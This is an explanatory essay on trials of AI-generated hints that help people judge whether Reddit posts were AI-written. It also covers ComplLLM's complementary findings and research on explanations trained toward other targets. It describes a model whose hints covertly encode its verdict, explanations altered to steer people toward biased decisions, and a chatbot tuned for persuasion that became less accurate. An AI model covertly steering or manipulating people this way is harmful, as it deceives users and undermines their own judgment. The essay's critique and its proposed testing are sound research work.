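The paper attributes the trial's unequal group sizes to random assignment, but if everyone had been equally likely to join each group, chance would almost never have produced groups as unequal as 230 and 119. The website may have been more likely to assign people to some groups, which would be harmless. Or more people may have dropped out of some groups before making a judgment, in which case the people who stayed might differ between groups and the comparison would be less reliable.

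### Two missing comparisons

Everyone in the main results and the appendix breakdown saw hints, so the trial can't show whether even the best hints were better than none. The 51.3% from the first stage can't serve as a no-hint baseline, because those volunteers had hints too. Their hints may even have made them less accurate. People were right less than half the time on AI posts, and the hints for those posts often pointed out signs of a human writer. If so, the training partly undid harm caused by other hints. But people might also lean towards answering "human" without any hints.

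Two of the researchers, Ziyang Guo and Jessica Hullman, had already shown why a group without explanations matters. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, they and their colleagues reanalysed an experiment on a similar task, spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced an AI system raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points compared with no explanation, while highlighting random words raised it by seven. Much of the benefit may have come simply from making people read more closely, which "Look for" hints could easily do too.

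The trial also had no group who saw the model's verdict. Shu and colleagues withheld it because they wanted people to study the post instead of adopting the model's opinion, which is a good reason if the aim is for people to judge for themselves. Withholding the verdict also means that the gap between the model's 85.7% and its readers' 54.6% isn't purely a failure to explain, since readers who knew the verdict could have copied it.

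The formula for joint accuracy gives a rough estimate of how people would have done with a plain verdict that was right 85.7% of the time. If they had treated it as they treated Theta's bare answers, accepting 67% of the right ones and recovering from 22% of the wrong ones, they would have been right about 61% of the time. At the rates from the visual puzzles with probabilities, that rises to about 70%. So a plain verdict might have led to slightly worse decisions than the best hints, or to clearly better ones. People react differently to different tasks, so only a trial could show which.

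### Teaching readers or tipping them off

A hint can give away the answer without stating it. "Look for typos" suggests a human writer, and "Look for polished sentences" suggests an AI. Shu and colleagues drew up lists of such words. In the first stage of the study, people judged AI posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hints sounded like a description of AI writing, and 37.3% of the time when they sounded like one of human writing. A simulator trained on these judgments would reward hints that sound like the right answer.

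The trained model's hints fit that pattern. In one AI-written post, a student asks for help building a computer processor for a class. The model's hints for this post included "carefully balanced disclaimers", "emotionally calibrated appeals" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences". "Balanced", "calibrated", "smooth" and "structured" are all on the researchers' list of words that suggest AI. For the same post, hints from the model trained on an LLM judge's preferences included "emotional authenticity" and "natural conversational flow". A reader could guess the intended answer from either set of hints without looking at the post.

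The LLM judge's preferences had the same problem in reverse. In 83.6% of its choices between two sets of hints for an AI post, it picked one that described human writing. This may be why people did so badly on AI posts when their hints came from the model trained on the judge's choices.

A verdict disguised in the tone of the hints is in some ways worse than an open one. People can't see how confident the model is, and they may believe they reached the conclusion themselves. If they only want the right answer, it may not matter whether they get it from the post or from the tone of the hints, but the model can be wrong. In training, the reward depended on who had really written the post, but for a new post the model has to rely on its own impression. If that impression is wrong, its wording will steer readers towards the wrong answer.

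Researchers could tell teaching from tipping off by reporting people's accuracy separately for posts that the model itself gets right and wrong. Suppose the model's impression is right for 80 of 100 posts:

| | Readers right when the model is right | Readers right when the model is wrong | Readers right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that do nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hints that tip readers off | 70% | 30% | 62% |
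| Hints that teach readers what to look for | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The last two kinds of hints produce the same overall score, and the trial reports only overall scores. But with the first of these two, readers are worse than chance at catching the model's errors.

A simpler test would be to show people the hints without the posts. If they can still name the writer about 60% of the time, the hints mostly encode a verdict. Researchers could also give people new posts without hints, as Michie's criterion requires, to see whether they had learned anything. People in the trial improved by about two percentage points over ten posts, but the analysis assumed the same rate of improvement in every group, so it can't show whether the trained hints taught people more than the others did.

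### Supplying what the reader lacks

People who already have a recommendation gain little from an explanation that repeats the reasons for it. If a friend has told a tenant to sue because the landlord never protected the deposit, a model would help more by mentioning a cleaning clause the friend overlooked than by repeating the point about the deposit.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a model to find information of this kind. In one of their tasks, an AI system estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has a heart problem, and a doctor also has a radiologist's written report. The model picks out findings in the report, such as fluid around the lungs, that the estimate doesn't already reflect. The researchers measure the value of these findings as

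*complementary value = best achievable score with the recommendation and the findings − best achievable score with the recommendation alone*

If the best possible use of the AI system's estimate alone gives the right diagnosis in 82% of cases, and the best possible use of the estimate and the findings together gives it in 84%, the findings add two percentage points. During training, the model received no reward for findings that weren't in the report, which discouraged it from inventing them. When nothing in the report would add to the estimate, the model received the full reward for returning an empty list.

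The "best achievable score" is what an ideal decision-maker would score, so this training needs no data on how people behave. This makes it easier than building a simulated reader, but the model could learn to point out facts that real people misunderstand or ignore. Guo and colleagues therefore tested the approach on people in a preregistered experiment.

In the experiment, 232 people judged whether the last reply in a conversation was toxic. A judgment counted as right if it matched the majority of a large group of earlier raters. Everyone saw a recommendation from one demographic group among those raters. Each person judged seven conversations with no further help and seven with each of three kinds of help.

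| Help besides the recommendation | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Patterns from a method that ignores the recommendation | 48.0% |
| A second AI system's verdict, without reasons | 48.2% |
| ComplLLM's findings | 60.9% |

Unlike the trial with Reddit posts, this experiment compared the findings with both no extra help and a plain verdict. People did at least 11 percentage points better with the findings than with either, which is some evidence that the findings help more than a model simply telling people the answer.

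However, the recommendation matched the majority for 84.7% of conversations in the full dataset. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, anyone who copied the recommendation every time would have scored about 85%, yet people scored about 50%. The paper doesn't explain this gap. Perhaps the experiment included unusually many wrong recommendations, or perhaps people ignored the recommendation. Until that is clear, it is hard to say how much the findings would help in ordinary use.

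The findings also came with a quotation from the reply and a sentence of explanation, so part of their advantage may come from the presentation. Some findings also nearly state the answer, as "promotes violence" does when the question is whether the reply is toxic. But the plain verdict stated the answer too, and it didn't help. People may trust a verdict more when they can see the words it is based on.

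Two doctors reviewed ComplLLM's findings for several patients and thought most of the findings made medical sense. One noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart problems. A doctor who relied on the model to find what the X-ray system had missed could have missed that history too.

### Training towards other targets

The same training would work with a target other than the right answer. A simulated reader predicts what people will decide, and the reward depends on how well that prediction matches whatever target the developer chooses. With enough data on its customers' choices, an insurer could replace "identifies the writer correctly" with "buys the more expensive policy" and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

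An earlier experiment showed that one model of human behaviour can easily serve opposite purposes. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) used explanations made of scores rather than text. In one task, people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw an AI system's prediction and a score for how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to it. The researchers trained small neural networks on the decisions of 272 people across four tasks. They then kept the AI system's prediction the same but changed the scores until the networks predicted that people would make the decision the researchers wanted.

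First they tried to make people biased, for example by steering them towards high incomes for men and low incomes for women. People's decisions became significantly less fair in three of the four tasks. Then they steered people towards the most accurate decision they could get by combining people's judgment with the AI system's, and people became significantly more accurate in the same three tasks. In both cases, people rated the altered explanations about as clear, useful and trustworthy as ordinary ones. The ratings are only indirect evidence that nobody noticed anything wrong, but they suggest a company couldn't count on its users to complain.

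LLMs can be steered towards a target in a similar way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's political opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two openly available models, this moved opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller of the two became about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

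The share of accurate claims also fell, by 2.2 percentage points. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because instructing a model to make up information produced more false claims without making it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think the loss of accuracy may be a by-product. The score rewarded changes of opinion regardless of accuracy. The training with Reddit posts similarly rewards hints that lead readers to the right answer, whether or not the hints are true.

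Even a well-meant training target can lead people to worse decisions. If a developer rewards a model for the average amount that tenants recover, the model will learn to talk tenants into going to court, even one who needs £300 this week. Scoring each explanation against goals the tenant stated beforehand would avoid this, but it is harder to automate.

Publishing the training target would show people what a model was rewarded for, but not what it learned to do, so outside testers would also have to measure its effect on people. They could check whether readers still catch the model's errors, compared with people who have no help, and whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one group, as they did when Li and Yin aimed for bias. They could also train a copy of the model to lead people to wrong answers. If readers follow the copy as readily as the original and rate its explanations as highly,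 their own judgment offers little protection, and they depend on the developer's choice of target.

The data need protection too. Shu and colleagues are releasing their judgments and trained model, which lets other researchers check and repeat the work. But Li and Yin steered people using records of how people respond to explanations, and they urge developers to keep such records secure. There is little to gain from steering people's guesses about old Reddit posts, but a bank or an insurer would have much more to gain from using records of how its customers respond to advice to steer them.
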